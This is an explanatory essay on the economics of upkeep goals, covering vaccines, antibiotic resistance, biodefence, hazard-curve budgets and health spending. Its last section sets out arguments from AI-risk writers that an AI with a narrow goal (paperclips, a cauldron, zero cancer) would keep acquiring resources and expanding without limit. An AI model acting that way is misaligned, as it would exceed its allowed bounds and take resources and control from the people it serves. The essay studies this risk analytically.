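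The virus can change during those six months. After WHO chose the vaccine strains for the winter of 2025–26, a new H3N2 variant called subclade K spread through the northern hemisphere. Early figures from the UK Health Security Agency suggested that the vaccine still reduced hospital visits for influenza by 70–75% in children but only 30–40% in adults.

Updating the influenza vaccine takes about as much work each year as the year before. The virus keeps changing, but the researchers who track it don't fall further behind. The work can even decrease, as it did when manufacturers went back from four influenza lineages to three because B/Yamagata had not been found in a confirmed natural infection since March 2020.

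### Drugs that wear out

Using an antibiotic helps to bring about resistance to it, whereas influenza would change even if no one made a vaccine. Suppose one bacterium in 100 million has a mutation that protects it from a certain antibiotic, and a patient's infection contains a billion bacteria. About ten of them are resistant before the patient takes the first dose. The drug kills the others, which leaves the ten with no competitors. The patient's immune system often kills those ten, but across millions of patients some resistant bacteria survive and spread.

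*Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021*, published in *The Lancet* in 2024, estimated that resistance caused 1.14 million deaths in 2021, counting only people who would have lived if the drugs had worked on their infections. It forecast 1.91 million such deaths in 2050, an increase of about 1.8% a year, partly because populations are ageing. WHO reported in 2025 that one in six laboratory-confirmed bacterial infections worldwide was resistant to antibiotics. Jones and colleagues found that drug-resistant microbes accounted for 21% of the "new" disease events they studied.

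Some drugs last much longer than others. British doctors began using methicillin in 1959 and found resistant *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of wound infections, within about two years. Vancomycin came into use in the 1950s, and the first fully resistant *S. aureus* infection appeared in 2002. The bacterium that causes strep throat is still sensitive to penicillin after more than 80 years. If medicine needs a certain number of working drugs at any time, researchers have to replace them at the rate

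new drugs needed per year = working drugs needed ÷ average useful life in years.

If each drug stays effective for 20 years, maintaining a supply of ten effective drugs would take one new drug every two years. If doctors could make each drug last 40 years, one every four years would be enough.

Several measures keep a drug effective for longer. Doctors can avoid prescribing antibiotics for viral infections, and hospitals can reserve new drugs for patients who need them. Vaccines and clean water help by preventing infections that would otherwise need treatment. Where resistance makes a microbe grow more slowly, using a drug less can let the sensitive strains recover, although this often takes years.

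Combining drugs can help far more. If one bacterium in 100 million resists any one of two drugs, and the mutations are independent, only one in 10 million billion resists both. An infection of a billion bacteria then has a one in 10 million chance of containing a bacterium that resists both drugs. Doctors treat tuberculosis with several drugs for this reason. The benefit disappears when bacteria pass one another a piece of DNA that carries resistance to several drugs, as many hospital bacteria do.

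AI is speeding up the search for replacement antibiotics. In August 2025, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) reported using generative AI to design more than 36 million candidate compounds. The team made 24 of them, and seven had selective activity against bacteria. One compound worked in mice against drug-resistant gonorrhoea and another against methicillin-resistant *S. aureus*. In October, researchers at MIT and McMaster University in Canada reported on enterololin, which AI helped them find and understand. It kills a narrow group of gut bacteria and spares most others, so fewer species come under pressure to become resistant.

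Faster discovery makes each replacement drug cheaper, but pathogens still become resistant, and doctors who expect a steady supply may use each drug more freely. Companies also still earn little from drugs that hospitals keep in reserve. In 2022 the English health service began paying a fixed yearly fee for access to two antibiotics, however much of them it used. The fee serves the maintenance goal by paying companies to keep working drugs available.

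### Deliberate and accidental release

A person or government that wants to cause an epidemic can look for gaps in the defences against it, whereas viruses in bats do not respond to health ministries' budgets. How much defence is enough against a deliberate attack therefore depends on what the attacker does.

Economists describe such situations with a formula that Gordon Tullock made popular in 1980:

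chance that the attack succeeds = attacker's spending ÷ (attacker's spending + defender's spending).

To hold the attacker's chance of success at 1%, the defender has to spend 99 times as much as the attacker. If the attacker's budget doubles, the defender's must double too. Under this formula, no fixed level of spending keeps the defender safe for good.

Escalation has a limit if both sides weigh costs against gains. Suppose success is worth $1 billion to the attacker and prevention is worth $10 billion to the defender. If each side spends the amount that is best for it given the other's spending, the attacker spends $83 million, the defender spends $826 million, and the attack succeeds 9% of the time. If success becomes worth $2 billion to the attacker, the defender's best choice rises by two thirds, to about $1.4 billion, but the attack's chance of success still rises to 17%.

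This is a model of a contest, not an estimate of any real threat. Real attackers may lack skill, change their minds or fear being caught. A government can also reduce their chances without matching their budgets, for instance by controlling access to dangerous materials. Agreements can hold down spending on both sides. The Biological Weapons Convention has banned biological weapons since 1975, but it has no inspectors, so each government must judge for itself whether others are complying.

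Synthetic biology, gene editing and AI are essential for better preparedness but have made it easier to engineer pathogens, according to *High Level Independent Panel Calls for Urgent Action from G20*, the National Academy of Medicine's announcement of a report on pandemic finance. Cheaper tools let both attackers and defenders do more with the same money, and nobody has shown which side gains more.

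Accidents involve no opponent, so they don't cause this kind of escalation. Their risk depends on how many laboratories handle dangerous pathogens and how careful each one is. If 100 laboratories each had a 0.1% yearly chance of an escape that started an outbreak, the chance of at least one would be about 10% a year. Halving the number of laboratories or the chance at each would roughly halve it. But a government that fears an attack may increase the risk of accidents by opening more laboratories to study possible weapons.

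### What earlier detection buys

Whatever its origin, an outbreak is easier to stop while it is small. In the early stages the number of cases grows by the same factor in each period, so

cases = initial cases × 2^(days elapsed ÷ doubling time).

If cases double every three days, one case becomes 1,024 after 30 days. Health workers who respond on day 21 instead of day 30 face 128 cases, one eighth as many, because they act three doublings earlier.

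| Doubling time | Cases if the response starts 9 days earlier | Head start needed to cut cases to one eighth | Growth in 100 days with no response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 12.5% of what they would have been | 9 days | About 10-billion-fold |
| 6 days | 35% | 18 days | About 100,000-fold |
| 18 days | 71% | 54 days | About 47-fold |

The last column is relevant to the "100 Days Mission", an international plan to have vaccines, treatments and tests ready within 100 days of detecting an outbreak. An outbreak that doubled every three days would run out of people to infect before then. A vaccine ready in 100 days would help against such a fast virus only if something else slowed the spread in the meantime. If the virus spread more slowly, like Ebola in West Africa in 2014, where cases doubled every two to four weeks, the vaccine could arrive while cases were still in the hundreds or thousands.

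The one-eighth figure depends on the response being equally effective whenever it begins. In practice, a small outbreak is also easier to control, because a health department that can trace the contacts of 200 patients can handle 128 cases but not 1,024. But if the response does nothing to slow the spread, detecting the outbreak nine days earlier prevents no cases.

Travel shortens the time available to contain an outbreak. In 2003 one person in a Hong Kong hotel infected ten others with SARS, a coronavirus disease, and six of them then boarded international flights. Madhav and colleagues report that outbreaks began in Hanoi, Singapore and Toronto within days of the first reported case in Hong Kong.

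Many places would also be slow to notice an outbreak. Gibb and colleagues found that outbreak reporting falls by a median of 32% with each extra hour of travel to a health facility. At that rate, a village three hours from a clinic would report only about 31% as many outbreaks as a village next to one. The hourly drop varied from 1% to 97% between diseases, so the median is a rough guide at best, but it suggests that some of the most useful spending on detection would be on ordinary clinics.

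Some evidence suggests that detection has improved. The Week's *Is the world becoming more vulnerable to future pandemics?* (2026) reports a finding by the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, which WHO and the World Bank set up, that faster detection may have kept some outbreaks from becoming large epidemics. Getting help to people has not improved in the same way. The board's *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage* (2026) notes that mpox vaccines took almost two years to reach the poorer countries affected, compared with 17 months for COVID-19 vaccines.

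People must also be able to act on a warning. Cullinan describes a 20-country study of COVID-19 that found protection failed where housing was crowded, work was insecure or people distrusted officials. In Indonesia, people without a national identity number could not get vaccinated.

### What preparedness costs and what governments pay

In 2022 WHO and the World Bank estimated that preparedness in low- and middle-income countries, and the international systems that support it, would cost $31.1 billion a year. At least $10.5 billion of this would have to be new international money, with $7 billion for the countries and $3.5 billion for global and regional work. The $31.1 billion was an estimate of the total need, part of which governments were already paying for, although Von Agris and colleagues describe all of it as a funding gap. Other estimates have ranged from $1.6 billion to $43 billion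 a year, depending on which countries and activities they covered.

The G20 High Level Independent Panel's *Closing the Deal* (2025) recommends a minimum of $15 billion a year in international funding and 0.1–0.2% of national income from every country. The national contributions would exceed $100 billion a year worldwide. It also recommends that richer countries devote 0.5–1.0% of their security and defence budgets to biological threats.

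Actual spending is hard to total because, as the panel admits, nobody tracks it well. The known international sums are small. The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts, awarded $499.6 million to 20 projects in February 2026, according to *The Crisis That Didn't Happen* (Fletcher, 2026). That is less than 5% of the $10.5 billion. *World better prepared for pandemics but gains remain fragile*, from DevelopmentAid, puts the fund's grants at just over $1.2 billion across three rounds.

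Overall aid for health fell by more than a fifth in 2025, to $39.1 billion, according to estimates quoted in Devpolicy Blog's *New and important research findings about global health financing* (2025). The panel's $15 billion would be 38% of that. In *The latest 2026 ODA projections reveal aid for health* (2026), the OECD expects direct health aid from the main donor governments to fall to its lowest level in almost two decades.

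The case for spending more depends on the losses it would prevent. The National Academy of Medicine puts average losses from future pandemics at more than $700 billion a year and the output lost to COVID-19 at $10–15 trillion. If the chance of another pandemic as costly as COVID-19 is 2–3% a year, average losses would be $200–450 billion a year. Spending $31.1 billion a year would pay for itself by preventing about 4% of losses if they average $700 billion, or about 16% if they average $200 billion.

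Von Agris and colleagues doubt that it would. They argue that much of the cost of COVID-19 came from lockdowns, which governments need not repeat, and that the panel assumes its measures will work. Money for preparedness may also come out of other health programmes, such as those for malaria, which is certain to kill people every year and receives about $3.9 billion a year worldwide. The Brownstone Institute, a US think tank that opposed lockdowns, funded their research. Their point about effectiveness is still fair, because large pandemics are too rare for anyone to compare losses with and without preparation.

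Spending also tends to follow the last disaster. Madhav and colleagues call this a pattern of panic and neglect, and it resembles what happened to malaria programmes once people stopped seeing malaria. Sassmannshausen (2026) reports in *Treat Pandemic Preparedness As Strategic ‘Biodefence’, Industry And Health Leaders Urge* that, to avoid this pattern, health officials and drug company executives have begun to ask for preparedness money as "biodefence", a matter of national security. Defence ministries have larger budgets, but they usually plan against opponents, so this approach could draw money towards threats from opponents, where spending escalates most easily.

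### Defences that work against many pathogens

A vaccine for one virus is of little use against the next, so its developers have to begin part of the work again each time. Clean indoor air, good respirators and broad vaccines could protect people against pathogens that nobody has identified. The yearly costs compare as follows:

specific defences = new threats per year × cost of responding to each

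general defences = fixed upkeep + new threats per year × remaining cost of each.

If two new threats a year each required a specific defence costing $10 billion, the total would be $20 billion a year. General defences that cost $12 billion a year and reduced the cost of each response to $2 billion would lower the total to $16 billion. If threats became three times as frequent, the difference would be much larger, with a total of $60 billion a year for specific defences and $24 billion with general ones. General defences also help against an attacker, who can't get round them simply by choosing a different microbe.

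Clean air works by lowering the dose. People who have a respiratory infection breathe out particles that carry the microbe, and filters or fresh air remove some of these before anybody else inhales them. Suppose that each case of a new virus would infect two other people, that 80% of infections happen through shared indoor air, and that cleaner air prevents three quarters of those. The reproduction number falls to

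2 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.75) = 0.8,

and the outbreak dies out, even if no one has identified the virus. Starting from 12, the lower estimate for measles, the same measures leave the number at 4.8, so an unvaccinated population would still have a large epidemic.

The three-quarters reduction in this example is an assumption. Engineers can measure how many particles a filter removes, but few good trials have measured how many illnesses filters prevent in real buildings. People also infect each other at close range and in homes without filters. The G20 panel lists air filters in schools, hospitals and workplaces among its research needs. Cleaner air would not prevent diseases that spread through water, mosquito bites or sex.

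The panel recommends regional stockpiles of elastomeric respirators, which are reusable rubber-like masks with replaceable filters and a long shelf life. If a mask lasts ten years in storage, a government has to replace a tenth of its stock each year, regardless of which new diseases appear. The masks protect only people who have one that fits and are willing to wear it.

Broad vaccines are further from use. The panel asks for investment in "universal" vaccines against influenza and coronaviruses, which would target parts of the virus that differ little between strains. The immune system often responds weakly to those parts, and they might still change under enough selective pressure. A universal influenza vaccine that gave lasting protection would end the need to choose vaccine strains twice a year, but countries would still have to vaccinate each new generation, as they already do against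 measles.

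## How much each extra unit of resources buys

A country that has kept a disease at zero can always spend a little more on keeping it there. Extra vaccinators, faster laboratories or a larger stockpile would each lower the hazard, which is the probability that the disease returns in a given year if it has stayed at zero until then. How far the hazard falls is hard to measure because returns are rare when a disease is close to zero. The dollar figures in the following model are therefore illustrations, not estimates for any real disease.

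### A simple hazard curve

Suppose that each extra billion dollars of yearly spending removes the same proportion of the remaining hazard. Then

*h* = *h*₀ × e^(−*kx*),

where *h* is the yearly hazard, *x* is yearly spending, *h*₀ is the hazard with no spending, *k* measures how effective the spending is, and e is about 2.718. Let *h*₀ be 0.5 and *k* be 1 per $1 billion. With no spending, the condition fails every other year on average, and each billion removes 63% of whatever hazard is left.

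| Yearly spending | Yearly hazard | Reduction from the next $1 billion, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50% | 31.6 |
| $1 billion | 18.4% | 11.6 |
| $3 billion | 2.5% | 1.6 |
| $6 billion | 0.12% | 0.08 |
| $10 billion | 0.002% | 0.001 |

The marginal return is *k* × *h*, which is always positive and always shrinking. Extra money never becomes useless on this curve, but it may cost more than it saves. Suppose that each failure causes a loss *L*, after which people restore the condition. The average yearly cost of prevention and failures together is

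*x* + *L* × *h*₀ × e^(−*kx*).

This total is lowest when the last dollar of spending prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss. Spending should therefore stop at

*x*\* = ln(*k* × *L* × *h*₀) ÷ *k*.

If a failure costs $1,000 billion, *x*\* is ln(500), or about $6.2 billion a year. At that level of spending, the hazard is 0.1% a year, so failures cost an average of $1 billion a year. Spending another $1 billion a year would reduce that average by only $0.63 billion.

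The best budget depends on the logarithm of the loss, so it rises slowly as the loss grows. If a failure were ten times as costly, *x*\* would rise by $2.3 billion to $8.5 billion, and if it were a thousand times as costly, to $13.1 billion. If a failure cost less than $2 billion, even the first dollar spent on prevention would save less than a dollar.

Economists use similar curves to decide how much companies should spend on computer security. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) reviews the best-known version, the Gordon–Loeb model, in which a company can bring the chance of a breach as close to zero as it likes but never to zero. For two broad classes of curve, and for the exponential curve, the best budget is at most 1/e, or about 37%, of the loss the company would expect if it spent nothing. In the example, $6.2 billion is 1.2% of the $500 billion annual loss expected without spending.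 The 37% limit fails for some other curves, but the model shows that a goal can always leave room for improvement and still justify only a modest budget.

### What it takes never to fail

A budget of $6.2 billion a year will not maintain the condition forever. At a constant annual hazard of 0.1%, the chance of avoiding failure is 37% over 1,000 years (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) and about one in 22,000 over 10,000 years. Any constant hazard above zero makes failure certain eventually, and a bigger constant budget only postpones it.

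Maintenance has a positive chance of never failing only if the yearly hazards add up to a finite total. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) derives this condition for human extinction, but the same mathematics applies to a disease. The hazard must approach zero fast enough. If it falls in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* is the number of the year, the years from 100 to 1,000 add about as much risk as the years from 1,000 to 10,000, and the total grows without limit. If it falls in proportion to 1/*t*², the total is finite, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on adds up to about 1.645.

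Suppose people want a total risk of at most 1% for all time. Dividing 1% by 1.645 gives a hazard of 0.61% in the first year, and the hazard in year *t* must be 0.61% ÷ *t*². On the exponential curve, this requires yearly spending, in billions of dollars, of

*x* = 4.4 + 2 × ln *t*.

| Year | Spending in that year |
|---|---|
| 1 | $4.4 billion |
| 10 | $9.0 billion |
| 100 | $13.6 billion |
| 1,000 | $18.2 billion |
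| 1,000,000 | $32.0 billion |

Spending never stops rising, but by year one million it rises by only about $2,000 a year. A schedule in which the hazard falls slightly faster than 1/*t*, in proportion to 1/(*t* × (ln *t*)²), costs even less, at about $24 billion in that year. With an end date, spending would not need to rise at all. A constant $17.7 billion a year would hold the total risk over a million years to 1%.

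People who weigh costs against losses may also end up with a finite total hazard. The hazard at *x*\* is 1 ÷ (*k* × *L*), so if the loss from a failure grows by 1% a year as society becomes richer, the best hazard falls by about 1% a year. Starting from 0.1%, all the later hazards add up to about 10%, which leaves a 90% chance of never failing. The budget rises by $10 million a year to keep the hazard falling at this rate.

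Trammell and Aschenbrenner reach a similar result with a fuller model of the economy. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they give up more consumption for safety. The yearly risk of extinction first rises with new technology and then falls. In one simulation, humanity has a 65% chance of never suffering a catastrophe, counting from about the present. That chance depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value. If it loses value too slowly, catastrophe is certain even under the model's optimal policy.

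New knowledge can also lower the hazard without a rising budget. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models AI safety research as a stock of knowledge that lowers every later hazard, whereas a vaccination campaign has to be repeated for each new group of children. In the disease example, a discovery that doubled *k* would cut the best budget from $6.2 billion to $3.5 billion a year and also halve the hazard. If a constant research budget halved a hazard every century, starting at 0.1% a year, the hazards would add up to about 14% over all time, and the chance of never failing would be 87%. But these gains end once researchers have nothing left to discover, and lowering the hazard further then requires more upkeep.

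### Other curves and a hazard floor

The slow growth in spending depends heavily on the exponential shape. Willemson, in *Extending the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, compares several curves that economists have proposed for computer security. One of them, in its simplest form, is

*h* = *h*₀ ÷ (1 + *x*),

with *x* again in billions of dollars. Reaching a hazard of 0.1% on this curve takes $499 billion a year instead of $6.2 billion. The best budget is $21.4 billion, which leaves a hazard of 2.2%, and it more than triples if a failure becomes ten times as costly. Keeping the total risk to 1% for ever with hazards that fall as 1/*t*² would take about $8 trillion in year 10 and $820 trillion in year 100, several times the output of the world economy.

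Another of Willemson's curves reaches zero at a finite level of spending. If the hazard were 0.5 × (1 − *x*/10)², where *x* is annual spending in billions of dollars, up to $10 billion a year and zero beyond that, $10 billion a year would maintain the condition for ever and an eleventh billion would add nothing. Willemson concludes that researchers need more evidence before they can favour any family of curves for computer security. Researchers also need more evidence before they can favour one for disease.

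A hazard floor, which is a level of hazard that no amount of spending can reduce, changes the exponential curve to

*h* = floor + (*h*₀ − floor) × e^(−*kx*).

With a floor of 0.1%, the best budget in the example hardly changes, but the hazard doubles to 0.2%, and the chance of lasting 1,000 years falls from 37% to 14%. An unlimited budget could raise that chance only to 37%, and no budget could give a positive chance of never failing. Spending $20 billion a year removes all but about two billionths of the removable hazard.

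*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Charles Jones, 2025) applies this curve to the risk that AI causes human extinction. In the main example, the risk is 1% over a decade, and spending can remove at most half of it. Counting only the lives of people alive today, the best budget is 15.8% of national income a year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. If spending could remove only a fifth of the risk, the best budget would fall to 5.9%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. In a third of them the best budget was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did too little to reduce it.

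Any goal that covers all future time probably faces some minimum level of risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the chance of natural catastrophes making humanity extinct is less than one in 870,000 a year. If the chance were exactly that, humanity would have a 32% chance of surviving a million years. Health spending would not lower this minimum, though better technology might, for example by deflecting asteroids.

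### Opponents and growing populations

An opponent who spends money on causing a failure can cancel the defender's spending. Suppose the hazard depends on the difference between the defender's spending *x* and the attacker's spending *y*:

*h* = *h*₀ × e^(−*k*(*x* − *y*)).

If the attacker matches every dollar the defender spends, the hazard stays at 50% however much the defender spends. If the attacker spends 50 cents for each of the defender's dollars, the defender's best budget is $11 billion and the hazard is 0.2%. If the attacker's budget is fixed, the defender's best budget rises by $1 billion for every $1 billion in the attacker's.

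This contest is less demanding for the defender than one in which the ratio of the two budgets determines the outcome, as in Tullock's formula for attacks. If the attacker has $100 billion a year, holding the attacker's chance of success to 1% would take $9,900 billion under Tullock's formula but only $104 billion in this contest.

The effect of a growing population depends on whether people can share the protection. A surveillance system or a vaccine design can serve everyone, so if the population and the hazard without spending both double, the best budget rises only from $6.2 billion to $6.9 billion. Vaccination and screening have to reach each person. If a second population of the same size needs its own $6.2 billion, the total doubles to $12.4 billion, and the chance of a failure in at least one population also doubles, to 0.2%. Bringing it back to 0.1% costs another $1.4 billion.

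A richer population can create new hazards too. In an earlier draft, Aschenbrenner warned that if risk grows strongly with the size of the economy and the returns to research diminish quickly, people may be unable to avoid an eventual catastrophe. *existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, an online critique, sets out the formula behind this:

hazard = constant × consumption^*ε* ÷ safety^*β*.

To hold the hazard steady, the output of safety measures must grow *ε*/*β* times as fast as consumption. If *ε* is 1 and *β* is 2, it must grow half as fast. If *ε* is greater than *β*, safety takes a growing share of the economy as long as consumption grows. The critique points out that little evidence supports the formula itself.

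### Discounting and endowments

Discounting the future does not change the best budget of $6.2 billion, because the spending and the loss it prevents fall in the same year and are discounted equally. Discounting does weaken the case for never failing. At a discount rate of 3%, a loss of $1,000 billion in 1,000 years counts for about 15 cents today.

The discount rate matters more if nobody can repair a failure. Suppose that every year without the disease is worth $30 billion and that a single failure ends this benefit for good. With a discount rate *r* and a constant budget, the value of the whole future is

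(30 − *x*) ÷ (*r* + *h*).

The budget that maximizes this is $6.0 billion a year if *r* is 3%, $7.0 billion if it is 1%, $9.2 billion if it is 0.1% and $29 billion if it is zero. A planner who gives every future year full weight would therefore spend nearly the whole benefit of each year on making the benefit last. The budget is still limited, because the benefit of each year is limited.

A single endowment can pay for upkeep for ever. A fund that earns 3% a year after inflation would need $6.2 billion ÷ 0.03, or about $207 billion, to pay out $6.2 billion every year. A fund of about $350 billion could cover the rising budget that keeps the total risk to 1% for ever, because its returns would outpace the slow growth in spending.

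The fund would have to last, though. Wars, fraud and governments short of money have ended many funds, and a 0.1% yearly chance of collapse would bring back roughly the same hazard floor. People would also still have to carry out the vaccinations and tests the fund paid for.

The work goes on in every version of the model, but the answers to the other two questions vary.

| Assumption | Does the work end? | Does the upkeep cost grow? | Do extra resources always help? |
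|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential curve, failures can be repaired | No | No: $6.2 billion a year | Yes, but above $6.2 billion they cost more than they save |
| Exponential curve, total risk of at most 1% for ever | No | Yes, slowly: $18 billion in year 1,000 and $32 billion in year one million | Yes, by ever smaller amounts |
| Hazard falls as 1/(1 + *x*) | No | No if failures are acceptable at $21.4 billion a year; very fast if the goal is never to fail | Yes, and the gains shrink slowly |
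| Hazard reaches zero at $10 billion | No | No | No, not above $10 billion |
| Hazard floor of 0.1% | No | No | Yes, but they cannot lower the floor |
| Opponent who matches every dollar | No | Yes, if the defender tries to get ahead, until the opponent runs out of money | Not while the opponent keeps up |
| Growing population, protection for each person | No | Yes, at least in proportion to the population | Yes, by ever smaller amounts |
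| Discounting at 3%, failure is permanent | No | No: $6.0 billion a year | Yes, but gains in the distant future count for almost nothing |
| Endowment of $207 billion | No, but fundraising does | No | Slightly, as a reserve |

### Health as a stock that wears out

The hazard curve treats each year's protection as if it vanished on 31 December. In reality much of it lasts and gradually wears out, as Grossman (1972), in *A Stock Approach to the Demand for Health*, assumed in a model of how individuals look after themselves. In this model people inherit a stock of health, which they can top up with medical care, their own time and things like diet and housing. The stock changes according to

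health next year = health this year + investment − depreciation rate × health this year.

In Grossman's model, a person dies when their stock of health falls to a certain minimum. Holding the stock steady takes investment equal to the depreciation rate times the stock. Someone with 100 units of health has to replace two units a year if health wears out at 2% a year, and eight if it wears out at 8%. The cost of each unit stays the same, so upkeep becomes more expensive only because health wears out faster.

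People in the model invest in health until the yearly return on another unit, in earnings and well-being, falls to the interest rate plus the depreciation rate (if the price of investment is steady). With interest at 3% and depreciation at 2%, another unit must return at least 5% a year to be worth buying. If depreciation rises to 8% with age, the required return rises to 11%, so older people choose to hold less health. The benefit is also limited because nobody can have more than 365 healthy days in a year.

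A person's upkeep rises over their life as their body wears. *Survivorship curves and existential risk* describes the human death rate as a constant hazard plus one that grows exponentially with age. If the unprotected hazard in the disease example doubled every eight years, the best budget would rise by about $0.7 billion each time. A population's total upkeep can stay level even while every member's rises, because births can replace deaths and keep the average age the same.

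### What health services get for extra money

England has some of the best data on whether health spending has diminishing returns. In *Estimating health system opportunity costs*, Hernandez-Villafuerte, Zamora and colleagues (2022) compared 151 local health bodies that spent different amounts on the same kinds of disease. They adjusted for differences in need and poverty, and measured mortality by years of life lost before age 75.

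On average, 1% more spending on cancer reduced cancer mortality by about 0.35%. The reduction was about 0.7% in the areas with the highest mortality and smaller than average in areas with low mortality. Spending on circulatory disease followed the same pattern. An Australian study also found that extra public spending did more good where health was worse.

These results support diminishing returns but do not fit the plain exponential curve very well. On that curve, an extra 1% of spending reduces the hazard by a larger percentage the more a country already spends. A curve with a floor fits better, since less avoidable mortality remains as mortality approaches the floor. For cancer in England around 2012, the floor would have included deaths from every tumour that doctors could not then prevent or cure.

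For infectious disease the pattern was reversed, and extra spending did more where mortality was already low. Hernandez-Villafuerte and colleagues suggest that contagion is the reason, because prevention works better where risk is lower. Spending that brings the reproduction number just below one can achieve far more than the spending before it. Returns on spending against an infectious disease may therefore increase at first.

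Some areas could have improved their results without extra money. Of the 101 local bodies with complete data, only two were fully efficient in all seven kinds of care studied. Areas that used their money well tended to have lower mortality and to gain less from extra spending.

This evidence is of little use for estimating spending near zero disease, because the area with the lowest cancer mortality was only 22% below the median. Two curves can both match the 0.35% figure at present spending but give very different results at much lower mortality. The next table compares an exponential curve with one on which an extra 1% of spending always cuts mortality by 0.35%.

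| Fall in cancer mortality | Spending needed on the exponential curve | Spending needed if 1% always buys 0.35% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 times the present level | 1.4 times |
| 50% | 3 times | 7 times |
| 90% | 8 times | 720 times |
| 99.9% | 21 times | 370 million times |

The two curves would be hard to tell apart in real data for a 10% fall in cancer, but they differ by a factor of about 18 million for a 99.9% fall. If there is a floor below which cancer cannot fall, even unlimited money may not be enough. A 99.9% fall would still leave far more than one case of cancer a year worldwide.

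Health economists often measure the marginal return by the cost of one more quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a year of life in full health or its equivalent. *The cost-per-QALY threshold in England* (Zamora and Towse, 2023) gives estimates for the National Health Service in England that range from about £5,000 to £18,317. *The marginal benefits of healthcare spending in the Netherlands* (Stadhouders, Koolman and colleagues, 2019) found that 1% more spending in Dutch hospitals produced 0.2% more QALYs, at a cost of €73,600 per extra QALY.

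Even the English range understates the uncertainty. Only 11 of the 23 categories of care had usable mortality data, so researchers had to assume how much good the other 12 did. They also had to decide how to convert deaths into QALYs and how long the effects of a year's spending last. One team estimated an 89% chance that an extra QALY cost less than £20,000, but this estimate accounted only for statistical error, not for uncertainty about these assumptions. Zamora and Towse found that other plausible assumptions put the cost between £20,000 and £30,000.

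NICE, which advises the NHS on which treatments are worth their price, raised its standard limit to £25,000–£35,000 per QALY from April 2026. The limit serves the same purpose as *x*\*. A drug that costs £100,000 per QALY still helps patients, but the NHS could usually do more good by spending the money elsewhere.

*BEYOND THE MARGIN* (2026) estimates that the NHS's average cost per QALY is £30,300 to £44,150, well above most estimates of the marginal cost. This doesn't fit a simple curve with diminishing returns, because if the NHS bought the most useful care first, its average QALY would cost less than its latest one. Inefficiency could explain the gap, and so could spending on the dignity and comfort of people who have few QALYs to gain. The estimate also depends on how much of the population's health is attributed to health care, and attributing less makes the average cost even higher.

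Comparisons between countries are also mixed. *Air pollution and life expectancy* describes a study of 210 countries that linked higher health spending to longer lives, especially in poorer countries, and another of 181 countries that found the link only in richer ones. *Socioeconomic, institutional, environmental, and demographic determinants of population health* covers 90 developing countries. Its main analysis associates an extra percentage point of government health spending with 0.114 more years of life expectancy, but the association becomes negative when the researchers limit the influence of extreme values.

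These estimates all describe health services that mostly treat sick people with the medicine of their time. If research produced a cheap and lasting means of prevention, it could replace much of that care and change how much health each extra unit of spending buys. The closest real evidence on spending when few cases remain comes from the campaigns against polio and Guinea worm. The cost per remaining case rose steeply in both, but donors could still afford the total budgets. Polio's budget now seems to depend more on how much donors are willing to pay than on how much money the work could use.

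## What an AI given such a goal would have reason to do

In the hazard model, people stop spending on prevention once they have better uses for the next dollar, even though spending it on prevention would make the disease slightly less likely to return. An AI whose only goal was to keep cancer at zero would have no better use for that dollar, so it would have reason to keep spending. For this reason, some writers on AI risk, including Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, think that even a modest goal could lead a very capable AI to acquire resources without limit.

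### A job that is never certain to be finished

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) describes an AI whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use extra resources to check that there are 32 and that each one meets the specification, then check again in case it made a mistake. Each test is less useful than the one before, but the AI keeps testing and acquiring the means to test as long as no other action looks better to it.

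Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, an entry in an online reference work on AI safety, borrows a scene from Disney's "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" in which Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron. Suppose the broomstick scores 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by 1 pm and 0 if it isn't. This goal concerns a single cauldron, it has a deadline, and no outcome scores more than 1. But the broomstick picks the action with the highest expected score, which here is the probability of meeting this goal. That probability never quite reaches 1, because the broomstick's cameras or memory might be faulty. Another bucket of water might raise it from 99.9% to 99.99%, so the broomstick keeps pouring and the workshop floods.

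Yudkowsky and Soares extend the argument in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect an advanced AI to have many preferences, and they think one awkward preference is enough to make it want everything. More resources might always satisfy that preference a little better, or the AI might never be certain it had achieved what it wanted. Or it might want to defend something until the end of time, even against aliens who might arrive in millions of years. Even an AI that only wanted a certain car to be red could spend energy making sure nobody ever painted it blue.

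If an AI with the goal of keeping cancer at zero finds a case in last year's medical records, it has already failed for that year and can't undo the failure, whereas an AI that recounts its paperclips and finds one too few can make another. Checking old records therefore doesn't help prevent cases. Looking for cells that could still become cancerous does help, and the cauldron argument applies in full to that search. An AI that is 99.9% sure of a year without cancer can still raise that probability by screening everyone once more, then building spare clinics in case the first ones close.

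The argument about defence fits this goal even better, because the goal has no end date. For an AI to have a lasting chance of never failing, the risk of failure each year must keep falling towards zero, and the AI could always prepare for one more war, earthquake or shortage that might interrupt prevention.

### Small gains and what they cost

Bostrom says unlimited acquisition would make sense "if there were no relevant cost to the agent". He expects an AI with mature technology to nearly meet this condition. A single space probe that could copy itself might settle much of the reachable universe, so even a tiny improvement in safety at home would justify launching it. Discounting the future would not stop the AI either, because it would give almost no weight today to either the benefit of a launch in 100 million years or the resources that launch would use. Bostrom adds that an AI without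 such technology, or one with equally powerful rivals, may not find more resources worth acquiring.

An AI with several aims can also set back the others by pursuing one too far. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to spend the week with their family and also to make one paperclip. Taking over the world to check on the paperclip would mean a month away from home, so the person stays home and accepts being slightly less sure about the paperclip.

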